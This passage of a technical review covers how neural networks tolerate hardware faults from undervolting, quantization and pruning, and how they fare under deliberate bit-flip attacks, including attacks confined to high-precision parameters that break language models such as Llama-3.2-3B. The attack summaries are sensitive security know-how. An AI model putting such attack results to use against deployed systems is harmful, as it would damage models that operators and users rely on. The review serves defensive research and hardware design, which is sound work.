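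Fornt and colleagues compared the power savings from lower precision and lower voltage in a detailed simulation of one accelerator. The accelerator multiplies one bit of each activation by one bit of each weight at a time, so an 8-bit multiplication takes 64 steps, a 4-bit one 16 and a 2-bit one four. It uses a safe 0.55 V for the high-order bits and can drop to 0.35 V for the low-order bits, where errors do less harm. The table gives its efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt.

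| Precision | Safe voltage | Maximum undervolting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 3.56 | 6.52 |
| 4 bits | 12.52 | 23.78 |
| 3 bits | 19.37 | 38.13 |
| 2 bits | 45.87 | 89.32 |

At the safe voltage, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the accelerator 3.5 times as efficient, and going from 8 to 2 makes it about 13 times as efficient. (The paper's text gives the 2-bit gain as 18 times, but its figures do not support that.) Undervolting as far as possible at most doubles efficiency again, partly because the memories keep using power, and it reduces accuracy.

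With only a negligible loss of accuracy allowed on ResNet-18, undervolting improved efficiency by up to 20%, and only at the higher precisions. The lower-precision networks lost accuracy more sharply because rounding had already added a lot of noise. An 8-bit version with the full 20% gain would reach about 4.3 on the table's scale, a third of what the 4-bit version achieves without any errors. A designer should therefore lower the precision first, if the network stays accurate enough, and treat undervolting as a smaller, additional gain.

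Savings in language models also depend heavily on where the errors occur. *ReaLM* simulates INT8 models on a 14-nanometre accelerator with a rated voltage of 0.9 V. The accelerator uses checksums to estimate how serious the errors are, and repeats a calculation at the rated voltage only when they are likely to affect the output. Running each type of calculation at its best voltage saved between 2.4% and 35.8% of that calculation's energy.

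The smallest savings were in layers whose output goes straight to a normalization step, which rescales all the values using their average and spread, so one very large error distorts every other value. Some of these sensitive layers are among the largest in the model. Weighting each layer's saving by its number of multiplications gives an average of roughly 14% for OPT-1.3B and 11% for LLaMA-3-8B, well below the headline figure of 36%. These savings are relative to earlier protection methods, not to an unprotected chip at 0.9 V, so they do not show how much power undervolting saves overall.

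### Low-voltage memory

Lowering the voltage of the memory instead of the arithmetic circuits produces errors more like the random bit flips in most simulations. *Minerva* (Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues, 2016) combined low-voltage memory with compression in a simulated accelerator for small networks. Using numbers narrower than 16-bit fixed point cut power by a factor of 1.5. Skipping multiplications by activations close to zero cut it by another factor of 2.0. *Minerva* calls this pruning, although it removes no weights. Lowering the memory voltage then cut power by a further factor of 2.7, for a combined factor of 8.1.

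Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs. The design relied on circuits that detect faulty bits and round the affected weights towards zero. The factor of 2.7 covers the whole reduction in voltage, including the part that caused no errors.

*EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to DRAM. The researchers measured errors in eight real memory modules, retrained networks with a gradually rising error rate, and put the most sensitive data in the most reliable parts of the memory. Retraining alone raised the tolerable bit error rate (BER) by 5 to 10 times. With accuracy within 1% of the original, DRAM energy fell by an average of 21% on an ordinary processor, 37% on a GPU, and 31% and 32% on two accelerators. Allowing no loss of accuracy reduced the saving on the ordinary processor from 21% to 16%.

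DRAM accounts for 30–80% of the energy used in the accelerator systems that Koppula and colleagues cite. A 32% saving in DRAM energy would therefore reduce total energy by about 10–26%.

*EDEN* also found that lower-precision networks were less resilient, in line with the FPGA results. But pruning the smallest weights made no significant difference to resilience, whereas pruning made VGGNet more sensitive on the FPGA. The results for pruning may differ because the faults in *EDEN* corrupt stored data, while undervolting the FPGA mainly disturbs its arithmetic and logic.

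### Operating at a 1% error rate

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, went further by training quantized networks to work with about one wrong bit in a hundred. They considered weights stored in on-chip memory (SRAM) and used measurements from 32 memory arrays to relate voltage to errors and energy. At that error rate, each memory access used about 30% less energy than at the lowest voltage without errors. This saving is therefore in addition to the one from removing the guardband, unlike the larger factors from Salami and colleagues and *Minerva*.

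Ordinary error correction can't cope with a BER of 1%. The usual code protects each 64-bit word with extra check bits and can repair one wrong bit. The chance that a word contains two or more is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ − 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³ ≈ 0.135

About one word in seven would stay wrong, and each word holds eight INT8 weights. At a BER of one in a million, the same calculation gives about one word in 500 million, which is why this kind of correction works well against rare soft errors.

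Stutz and colleagues instead made the network itself more tolerant of bit errors. Their main test network had 5.5 million weights and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a BER of 1%, its 8-bit version would have about 440,000 wrong bits.

They first changed the quantization. They gave each layer its own range, which limits the size of an error. They also rounded weights to the nearest level instead of down, and stored them as unsigned integers. These changes hardly affected accuracy without faults, but at a bit error rate of 0.5%, they cut the share of images that an 8-bit network misclassified from 24.76% to 11.28%. Rounding mattered even more at 4 bits. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, a network with weights rounded down did no better than guessing, while one with weights rounded to the nearest level misclassified 5.75% of images.

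### Why weight clipping helps

The second change was weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1. A narrower range reduces the error from each bit flip, but that alone does not make the network less vulnerable. If every weight shrinks by half, the correct sums shrink along with the errors.

Clipping helps because it makes the network rely on more weights. Training pushes the network to score the correct class much higher than the others, and if no weight can be large, the network can do so only by using many weights together.

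Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1. Without clipping, ten weights of 1 and ninety close to zero might produce a sum of 10. With weights limited to 0.1, all 100 have to be at the limit to give the same sum. Flipping a weight's top bit changes the sum by 1, or 10%, in the unclipped layer, where weights range from −1 to 1, but by only 0.1, or 1%, in the clipped layer.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to give the right class a probability of 90% instead of 100%, which weakens the reward for high scores. At a BER of 1%, this network had a classification error of 29.40%, compared with 13.08% for the network trained towards 100% with the same weight limit.

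This redundancy may make the network harder to prune, because clipped networks have fewer weights at zero and more near the limit. Clipping too tightly can also reduce accuracy. With the tightest limit, 0.025, the network could no longer reach high scores, and it misclassified 7.10% of images even without bit errors.

### Training with random bit errors

The third change was to flip random bits during training. At each step, the software quantizes the weights, makes a second copy with random bits flipped, and tests both copies on the same images. It then updates the original weights to improve their average result. The software starts flipping bits only after the network has learned the basics, because otherwise training may fail.

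The table shows the share of images misclassified, averaged over 50 random sets of bit errors. Both clipped versions have a separate limit for each layer.

| Version | No bit errors | BER of 0.5% | BER of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, robust quantization only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% |
| 8-bit, with clipping | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% |
| 8-bit, with clipping and error training | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% |
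| 4-bit, with clipping | 4.63% | 6.15% | 7.34% |
| 4-bit, with clipping and error training | 4.83% | 5.95% | 6.65% |

Most of the improvement came from clipping, which needs no knowledge of the hardware. Stutz and colleagues report energy savings of about 20% at 8 bits for an accuracy loss under 0.8 percentage points, and about 30% at 4 bits for a loss under 2 points. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reports losses of up to 1 and 2.5 points for the same savings.

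The 4-bit network saves more, but it tolerates errors only about as well as the 8-bit network. At a BER of 1%, each did about 1.8 points worse than without errors, so either could save about 30% per memory access for a similar loss. This agrees with the earlier calculation that integer formats with the same range are degraded about equally at the same BER.

But the 4-bit network needs half as many bits. If memory energy is proportional to the number of bits read, the 4-bit network uses 50% of the energy that the 8-bit network uses at the safe voltage, and about 35% if its voltage is lowered until the BER reaches 1%. Of that total saving of about 65 points, lower precision provides 50 and lower voltage provides about 15.

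Using new random errors at every training step matters because each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. The team also trained a network on one fixed pattern with a BER of 2.5%. With that pattern, the network misclassified 7.87% of images. When a higher voltage reduced the BER to 1%, it misclassified 14.14%, even though all the remaining errors had been present during training. The network had presumably learned to rely on some of the errors. Even with clipping, a network trained this way misclassified 61.59% of images with random errors at the original rate.

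Networks trained on random errors also worked with error patterns measured on real chips. On one chip, the errors ran along memory columns and could hit the top bits of many weights at once. The best network misclassified 7.34% of images on that chip at a bit error rate of about 1.08%.

Three limits make the savings smaller or less certain in a complete device:

- **Other parts of the chip also use power.** The 20% and 30% are savings in memory energy. On the FPGA that Salami and colleagues tested, the on-chip memory used less than 0.1% of the on-chip power, so the same saving would be negligible.
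- **Activations are harder to protect.** They often share the chip's memory with the weights. With an error rate of 0.5% in the activations, a clipped 8-bit network misclassified 21.58% of images. Training for such errors reduced this to 10.16%.
- **Harder tasks leave less margin.** On TinyImageNet, a more difficult set of photographs, a BER of just 0.001% raised the error of a normally quantized network by more than 7 points. Training with random errors also helped less than it did on CIFAR-10.

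### Larger models trained for faulty hardware

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) tested whether this kind of training still works as language models grow. They trained thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million parameters on simulated low-voltage hardware. The hardware checks each sum after every four products and discards those four if it finds an error, so an error of any size only removes four terms from the sum.

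The study measures a model's useful capacity by the size of the ordinary model that would perform equally well on fault-free hardware. If a fault-trained model with a billion weights only matches an ordinary one with 500 million, its useful capacity is 50%. As the models grew, this share fell and then rose. Ordinary models failed badly under the same faults, and training them on more text could make them even worse.

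A useful capacity of 50% means the model needs about twice as many operations as an ordinary one of equal quality. The faulty hardware therefore saves energy only if it uses less than half as much per operation. If energy falls with the square of the voltage, the voltage has to be about 30% below the lowest level at which ordinary hardware is reliable. Stutz and colleagues' 30% memory energy saving corresponds to a cut of only about 16%.

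McCourt and colleagues suggest that future hardware could save far more energy than this, but they did not measure any savings. They also found that models need more training data as the fault rate rises. They estimate that testing the trend on models with about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours.

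## What happens when an attacker causes the faults

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) call attackers "blind" if they can disturb a chip but can't control which bits change, and "surgical" if they can choose the bits. A blind attacker causes faults much like random ones, so average results from random bit flips give a rough idea of the damage. Those averages are a poor guide to what a surgical attacker can do, because that attacker needs only one harmful set of bits, however rare it is.

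### Faults the attacker cannot choose

Hong and colleagues simulated 300 blind attacks on an FP32 version of VGG16, using error patterns from 12 memory set-ups. On average, 62% of the attacks reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. The program crashed only six times, so an operator would rarely have had an obvious warning.

An FP32 network is easy to damage even with random bit flips. About 42% of the weights sampled from this network had a bit that could do this much harm if flipped alone, usually the top exponent bit. If each of those weights has only one such bit, about one random flip in 76 is harmful, and 76 random flips have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful flip.

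Breier and colleagues compared number formats under a blind attack on real hardware. They stored four image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, in a memory chip one 4 MB section at a time. After a single electromagnetic pulse, they used an undamaged GPU to test the damaged network on 4,096 ImageNet photographs. The table's second column is calculated from ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights.

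| Format | Share of ResNet-18 that fits in 4 MB | Average share of bits corrupted | Share of weights made invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 9% | 5.97% | 1.3% |
| FP16 | 17% | 6.07% | 0.1% |
| INT8 | 34% | 7.51% | none |
| INT4 | 68% | 6.15% | none |

The floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy after one pulse. Four megabytes hold about a million FP32 weights, so a pulse made roughly 13,000 of them invalid, and any sum that includes an invalid weight is invalid too. Integers have no invalid values, and the integer networks generally kept much more of their accuracy, even though a pulse reached a larger part of each. Shrinking a network reduces the number of wrong bits caused by radiation, but not by a pulse, because a pulse disturbs a fixed amount of memory.

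The best result was for INT8 VGG-11, which kept a top-1 accuracy of about 70% when the pulse hit the middle of the network, essentially the same as its 68.2% without faults. Hitting the first or last section reduced accuracy substantially. One layer in the middle takes up 98 MB in INT8, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. The early layers are so small that all of their weights fit in one 4 MB section.

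INT4 also withstood the pulses better than floating point overall, but Breier and colleagues prefer INT8. Without faults, INT8 came within 0.4 percentage points of FP32's accuracy, while INT4 lost up to 1.5 points. A bit flip also tends to change an INT4 weight more than an INT8 weight, and a corrupted byte damages two INT4 weights instead of one. By the same calculation as for INT8, a pulse would change about 1.2% of the INT4 weights in VGG-11's largest layer, twice the INT8 share.

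The type of damage may have exaggerated the advantage of integers. Many corrupted bytes held all ones, or all ones except the last bit. In an exponent field, this pattern makes a floating-point weight enormous or invalid. In the two's complement integer format that Breier and colleagues describe, these bytes represent −1 and −2, which are close to zero on a scale from −128 to 127. In INT8, the fault is therefore more like pruning a weight than flipping its top bit, although their paper says it sets the weight to its maximum. In INT4, −1 and −2 are an eighth and a quarter of the largest weight, so the same pattern does more damage.

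The pattern was also nearly identical from one pulse to the next, so the errors were not independent random flips. Another chip might produce a pattern that does less damage to floating-point networks. The test also left out the processor, where the weight format may offer no protection. Breier and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaine and colleagues in which making a microcontroller skip one instruction could change an 8-bit network's answer.

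Even so, both studies suggest that designers don't need to give up INT8's power savings to protect a network from a blind attack on memory. Returning to floating point would use more power and probably make the network easier to damage.

Savings from undervolting are less secure. Stutz and colleagues note that an attacker can also lower a chip's voltage, which causes errors like those from the operator's own undervolting. Their training with random errors helps against this. But if the operator already runs the chip at the lowest voltage the network can tolerate, a small further drop can multiply the errors. To keep a margin against attack, the operator has to give up some of the power savings.

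### Faults the attacker chooses

In most of the 19 floating-point networks that Hong and colleagues studied, flipping one particular bit reduced the network's accuracy by more than 90%. Between 40% and 50% of the weights in most of the networks had a bit that could reduce accuracy by more than 10% if flipped. The share was below half largely because ReLU makes many negative weights harmless. When the team used an activation function that lets negative values through, the share rose from 50% to 99%.

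Quantization largely removed this weakness in a small digit classifier. In the FP32 version, 49% of the weights were vulnerable to a single flip, compared with none in the 8-bit version and 1% in a binary version. But an attacker may be able to flip more than one bit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

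Rakin and colleagues needed similar numbers of bit flips at 8, 6 and 4 bits. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the largest change from one flip was the same at every width, because an attacker who can choose which bits to flip will pick those that cause the largest changes.

*T-BFA* (2020) tested attacks with more specific goals on ResNet-20, a small classifier with ten classes. The table shows the average number of bit flips needed to make the network put every image in one class, to make it mistake one class for another, and to cause that same mistake while trying not to affect the other classes.

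| Bits per weight | Accuracy without faults | All images into one class | One class mistaken for another | Same, trying to spare other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.9% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 92.4% | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 91.3% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 37.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

Only the 2-bit network was clearly harder to attack for every goal. The 4-bit figure of 16.4 varied widely between runs, and those attacks failed to preserve accuracy on the other classes, which fell to about 13%. All the figures come from one pair of classes, so small differences between rows mean little.

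The improvement at 2 bits probably occurs because typical weights are already large compared with the range, as in a binary network, so an attacker has to change many of them to outweigh the rest.

Quantizing from FP32 to INT8 to save power therefore also makes this attack somewhat harder, and going further to INT4 makes little difference. But needing 13 bit flips instead of one is not much protection against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

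### Binarization as a defence

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed binary weights as a defence. To reduce a ten-class classifier to near guessing, an attacker needed 19.3 times as many chosen bit flips in ResNet-20 as in the undefended version, and 480.1 times as many in VGG-11.

*T-BFA* weakened that case with an attack that forces every image into one class. This also reduces accuracy to 10%, but takes fewer bit flips than the attack that He and colleagues tested, which was meant to reduce accuracy in general. Binary ResNet-20 failed after an average of 35.5 flips, compared with 5.2 for the 8-bit version. Under the earlier attack, the binary network took 541 flips, according to Stutz and colleagues.

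Binary weights still made the attack about seven times harder, but they also lowered accuracy without faults from 91.9% to 88.2%. *Aegis* (2023) reports that such defences can make a network more vulnerable to some targeted attacks. A designer might reasonably use binary weights to save power, but should not rely on them to stop an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

### Faults among the high-precision parameters

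Even without choosing individual bits, an attacker may be able to confine faults to the few parameters, such as biases, that quantized networks keep in high precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* measured the effect of this targeting on six image and speech networks and four language models.

When the researchers spread up to 64 bit flips evenly over all the parameters, the median accuracy of most models barely changed, and the language models dropped to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. When they confined the flips to the high-precision parameters, all ten models dropped to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. For each model, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

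Reducing the other weights to 6 or 4 bits didn't help, because the vulnerable parameters kept their original precision. Two image classifiers failed in 94.6–98.7% of runs, and the language model Llama-3.2-3B failed in 96% at either width.

Very small networks are also vulnerable to evenly spread faults, because high-precision parameters make up a larger share of their bits. These parameters take up 9.7% of the bits in DS-CNN, a network with 22,600 parameters that recognises spoken commands. Evenly spread bit flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs.

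Compression gives little protection against these attacks, but going back to full precision would not solve the problem, since every weight would then be in a high-precision format. It would make more sense to protect the small group of parameter bits that do the most damage when corrupted, which is less than 0.04% of the total in the four language models.

*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) classes quantization as a partial defence because it raises the number of weight flips an attacker needs. But the faults in that study were in the compiled program that runs the network, so they bypassed defences that check or strengthen the weights.

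### Pruned networks under attack

Pruning protects against random faults mainly by leaving fewer bits to hit. That protection is lost if an attacker can choose which bits to hit, and pruning then helps only if it removes the bits that could do the most harm.

Comparisons between networks of different sizes don't settle whether pruning makes a network more vulnerable to attack. *T-BFA* concludes that compact networks are more vulnerable to having all their images forced into one class. On ImageNet, this took 17.3 bit flips in MobileNetV2, with 2.1 million parameters, and 32.6 in ResNet-18, with 11 million. But ResNet-34, with 21 million parameters, needed only 21 flips. The three networks also differ in design, so comparing them is a poor substitute for comparing pruned and unpruned versions of the same network.

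The pruning test by Dangarikar and Merkel also doesn't show whether pruned networks are more or less vulnerable to an attacker, because it set random weights to zero, which is much milder than flipping carefully chosen bits. But they found that training their network to resist altered images, a defence against another kind of attack, made it more sensitive to zeroed weights.

Pruning could remove the redundancy that protected VGG-11 from a blind attacker's electromagnetic pulses. If pruning shrank its largest INT8 layer by 90%, to 9.8 MB, a pulse that changed 0.6% of the original layer would change about 6% of the smaller one. None of these studies tested that case, so it is unclear how much accuracy the pruned network would lose.

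### Training networks to resist chosen errors

During training, Stutz and colleagues exposed 8-bit networks to errors chosen to do harm, so that the networks would learn to withstand them. They used the same quantization and weight clipping that made the networks tolerate low voltage. They then attacked each finished network in up to 80 ways and recorded the worst result. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each version misclassified.

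| Version | No errors | Up to 160 chosen errors | Up to 320 | Up to 480 | Up to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| With clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random-error training | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| With clipping and chosen-error training | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

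The network given chosen-error training misclassified 26.22% of images with 320 errors, while the network with only robust quantization did worse than guessing. This is a large improvement, but the first network's error rate was still nearly five times its normal rate, with only seven wrong bits per million. With 640 errors, this network misclassified more than three-quarters of the images.

Random-error training did almost as well, and slightly better at 160 and 480 errors. This is surprising, because training on random changes to images usually gives little protection against changes an attacker chooses. But these networks had trained with about 880,000 wrong bits at a time, including 110,000 top bits. Like clipping, training with so many errors makes a network rely on many weights, so an attacker can find fewer individual weights that matter greatly.

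The defence keeps the network's memory savings because it adds no stored bits, but it restricts the choice of normalization. Under the older attack from Rakin and colleagues, 160 errors raised the clipped network's error rate to only 14.84% when it used group normalization, which rescales values using averages calculated for each image. The same number of errors raised it to 89.48% with the more common batch normalization, which uses fixed averages from training. Calculating new averages for each image uses some extra energy.

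The protection was also weaker on the harder TinyImageNet photographs. With chosen-error training, the error rate there rose from 37.83% with no chosen errors to 61.06% with 160 and 97.73% with 240. All these results cover only the attacks the team tried, and the history of binarization shows how much a stronger attack can change such results.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, instead use software to add random dummy operations while the network runs, so that flips aimed at particular bits have roughly the effect of random ones. They report that this preserved accuracy and made attacks much less successful, even when the attacker could flip more bits. A quantized network's resilience to random flips would then also help protect it against targeted attacks, but the dummy operations use some of the energy that quantization saves.

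## What it costs to protect a compressed network

Protection usually uses up only a small part of what compression saves. In one image classifier, 8-bit weights cut memory use by 75%, and adding error correction for the critical weights reduced that saving to 71%. But protection can use up most of the saving if pruning removes little from the network or the protection method needs a lot of extra arithmetic.

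Each method covers only some kinds of fault.

| Method | Faults it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | flipped bits in stored data | memory for check bits |
| Duplicated weights or channels | errors in one of the copies | memory and running time |
| Activation limits | faults that make an activation unusually large | running time |
| Checksums | arithmetic errors in matrix products | extra circuits and repeated calculations |
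| Fault-aware training | faults like those simulated in training | training time, sometimes accuracy |

None of these methods stops a fault in the control circuits from crashing the chip.

### Error-correcting codes

The usual error-correcting code for memory adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word, an overhead of 12.5%. This percentage is the same whether the word holds two FP32 weights or 16 INT4 weights, so a smaller network needs proportionally fewer check bits. *LEAN* (2026) puts the overhead of codes that cover every weight bit at 12–20% of a model's memory.

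Giving each weight its own code is more expensive. To repair one wrong bit in a weight of B bits, the code needs r check bits, where:

2ʳ ≥ B + r + 1

A 32-bit weight needs six check bits (19% overhead), a 16-bit weight needs five (31%), an 8-bit weight needs four (50%) and a 4-bit weight needs three (75%). The overhead rises as precision falls, so designers have a reason to protect only some of the weights.

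Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, flipped random bits in LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, each in four number formats. They used the results to train a program that predicts which other weights are critical. In the versions they protected, they added check bits only to critical weights, meaning those where a flip could lower accuracy by more than 0.5%. The memory also stores a one-bit label for every weight to show whether it has check bits.

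The table converts their overheads for ResNet-18 into bits per weight.

| Format | No protection | Code on every weight | Code on critical weights, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 38 | 37.3 |
| 32-bit fixed point | 32 | 38 | 33.5 |
| 16-bit fixed point | 16 | 21 | 17.4 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 8 | 12 | 9.2 |

Protecting only the critical weights saved little in the FP32 version because about 72% of the weights were critical, probably due to their exponent bits. Only about 5% were critical in the 8-bit version, so quantization makes selective protection much more useful.

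The labels now account for most of the extra storage, adding 12.5% to the 8-bit network, while the check bits add only 2.5%. The total of 15% is slightly more than the 12.5% for the usual 64-bit code, but the selective scheme can repair one error in each critical weight, whereas the 64-bit code can repair only one in every eight weights. The paper's reported saving of up to 79% is relative to giving every weight its own code, not to the 64-bit code.

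### A memory budget for ResNet-18

Converting ResNet-18 from FP32 to 8 bits reduces the memory needed for its weights by 75%. Selective protection adds back 1.2 bits per weight, which lowers the saving to 71%. A separate code on every weight would add back four bits per weight and lower the saving to 62.5%.

This budget compares a protected 8-bit network with an unprotected FP32 one, but the FP32 network would need protection too. With selective codes on both, compression cuts memory from 37.3 to 9.2 bits per weight, a saving of 75%, which is the same percentage as when neither network is protected.

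The budget covers memory, not power. If the energy for reading weights is proportional to the number of bits, the same percentages apply to that energy, not counting the energy used to check the codes. Arithmetic also uses power, and the codes don't protect it from faults.

### Using the less important bits

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers without using extra memory. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in error-tolerant layers. This changes those weights so little that the 8-bit networks tested on small photographs kept their accuracy. But the space runs out once about 48% of a model is protected, and INT4 weights have too few spare bits for the scheme to work.

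With 12% of the bits in the protected layers flipped, an 8-bit ResNet-18 still classified 93.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.1% without faults. That test assumed no flips in the layers holding the check bits, and accuracy fell to 89.3% when those layers were hit too. Natural radiation would normally cause a far lower bit error rate, so both results matter mainly for very low voltages and deliberate attacks.

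Rahaman and colleagues also designed a hardware checker, which added 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and 0.63% to its dynamic power. The checker uses a simpler code that only detects errors. Software has to correct them, and the 0.63% doesn't include the energy for that.

Another way to save is to leave bits unprotected where errors are harmless. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that this was safe for the lowest six bits in FP16, four in BF16 and 15 in FP32. Their error-correction circuit is 27.8% smaller than the standard one. They also propose storing less important bits at a lower voltage, which would make the memory about 4% larger.

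The researchers estimate that the lower voltage cuts the energy for reading BF16 values by about 17%, before counting the circuits that connect the two voltages. Those circuits use 16 femtojoules per read, which they give as 2.1% of the memory's energy. They put the net saving at 6.3 femtojoules, which by that measure would be less than 1% of the memory's energy, so the 17% figure is a poor guide to what a complete memory would save.

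The method doesn't work for FP8 or FP4 weights, which have too few mantissa bits to leave any unprotected, but it could still protect the wide accumulators that compressed networks need. Mubarik and colleagues argue that each remaining weight bit becomes more critical as compression removes redundant ones. In INT8, though, flips in many of the bits do fairly little harm. In simulations by Ma and Bloom, the lowest six of the eight bits accounted for only about 13% of the damage from single flips.

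### Duplicated channels and activation limits

Storing three copies of every weight, as in the CERN chip, allows a majority vote but adds 200% to a model's size. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reports an overhead of 1% from storing three copies of only the most influential weights.

*Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* duplicates the most vulnerable channels and adds a correction step after each layer. For duplicated channels, the step compares the two copies of each output. If they differ but both are within the normal range, it keeps the smaller value. If only one is in range, it keeps that one, and if neither is, it outputs zero. For channels without a copy, it only replaces out-of-range values with zero. The method runs on ordinary chips because it changes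 only the network.

The range check, which limits activations, provided most of the protection. Without protection, an FP32 version of AlexNet lost 26% of its accuracy at a BER of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the range check alone, it lost less than 4% at 10⁻⁴, a rate 200 times higher. The check increased running time by at most 11.4% across the three networks in the study. Also duplicating 15% of the channels reduced the remaining accuracy loss by 17–38%, but made the networks 6.7–12% slower than with the range check alone.

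Quantized networks may gain little from activation limits because faults can't make their weights enormous. In Ma and Bloom's tests of small INT8 networks, clipping the activations made almost no difference. An engineer using INT8 could therefore leave out the limits and save the running time they add.

The hardening study also pruned its networks, removing the least vulnerable channels before duplicating 15% of the rest. Its timings, all measured on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, provide a second estimate of the overhead of protection.

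| Network | Memory saved by pruning | Memory saved after protection | Running time saved by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.9% | 81.4% | 11.2% |
| VGG-11 | 15.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 17.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

AlexNet kept nearly all of its memory saving because pruning left so little of the network to duplicate. In the two VGG networks, protection used up more than three-quarters of the saving. Pruning also lowered their accuracy by almost a percentage point, so the small saving that remained may not be worthwhile.

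The 24% speed-up from pruning a protected network was for AlexNet. The speed-up was only 1% for VGG-11 and 4.7% for VGG-16. The protected and pruned AlexNet took 6% less time than the original AlexNet with no protection. In the VGG networks, pruning saved less time than protection added.

The pruned networks were also more resilient than the unpruned ones when both had protection, but this comparison used equal bit error rates, so the smaller networks received fewer flips. The study simulated the flips in FP32 and did not measure energy. Guillemé and colleagues found that pruning made networks more sensitive to a single fault.

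### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can detect arithmetic errors without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a layer has inputs 5 and 6 and two outputs, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The hardware can also compute this total by adding the two sets of weights, which gives (4, 6), and then multiplying by the inputs: 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault changes the 39 to 55, the outputs add up to 72 and the totals no longer match.

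For a large matrix, one extra row of sums can check hundreds of outputs, so detecting errors adds little computation. The check misses a weight that was already wrong when the hardware calculated the checksum, because both of the totals being compared then contain the same error. Memory therefore needs its own protection.

*ReaLM* adds checksum circuits to a low-voltage accelerator for INT8 language models, increasing its area by 1.42% and its power by 1.79%. Repeating a calculation at the rated voltage can use much more energy than the checksums do. If the accelerator did this after every error, the repeats could use up the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

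Many errors don't need correcting. In the more resilient parts of OPT-1.3B, the only model tested this way, a few large errors or many small ones had little effect, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious harm. The accelerator therefore ignores errors below a certain size, counts the rest, and repeats the calculation only if the count exceeds a limit. That limit is stricter for the sensitive layers that feed a normalization step.

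For one type of calculation in OPT-1.3B at 0.72 V, unprotected errors raised perplexity by 18.54. The selective method kept the increase to 0.29 and used 23.1% less energy than earlier protection methods. The savings across all types of calculation, which range from 2.4% to 35.8%, also account for the energy used by repeated calculations. These figures come from circuit designs and simulated errors, not a finished chip. The checks do not cover the separate vector units that many accelerators use when generating text for one user at a time.

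*Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes an error-correcting code that protects both stored weights and arithmetic without adding parameters. Detecting errors takes little computation, but correcting them requires solving an optimization problem, and making that step more efficient remains a goal.

### Fault-aware training

Training a network to tolerate faults, as Stutz and colleagues did with random bit errors, doesn't increase its size or the computation needed to run it. It can also reduce the need for other protection. *FAT* (Zahid and Gambardella, 2020) injected faults into the convolutional layers of quantized networks during training. Systems with redundant hardware had higher worst-case accuracy and needed less hardware when they used these networks.

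Training a large network takes a lot of computation, especially if each chip has a different pattern of faults. *FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) avoids most of this computation by accounting for a chip's stuck memory cells when quantizing the weights. At a 4% fault rate, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by an average of 76%. The method handles permanent faults in weight memory, so it does not help with new particle strikes.

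Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026) combine fault-aware training with training to resist adversarial inputs (images altered to cause mistakes) in *RESQ*. They first train the network to ignore small changes in its inputs, then freeze the layers that matter most for this resistance and train the others with random bit flips. Finally, they quantize the weights and store three copies of the most significant bits.

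They report gains of up to 12.47% in fault resilience and 10.35% in resistance to adversarial inputs. The first figure is for ResNet-18 at the lowest BER they tested, where accuracy rose from 79.05% to 91.52%. Gains were often larger at higher BERs. The table compares each network's accuracy with that of an ordinary quantized version at the highest BER tested for that network.

| Network | Ordinary quantized version | RESQ version |
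|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.99% | 74.71% |
| VGG-11 | 10.01% | 13.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.17% | 93.68% |
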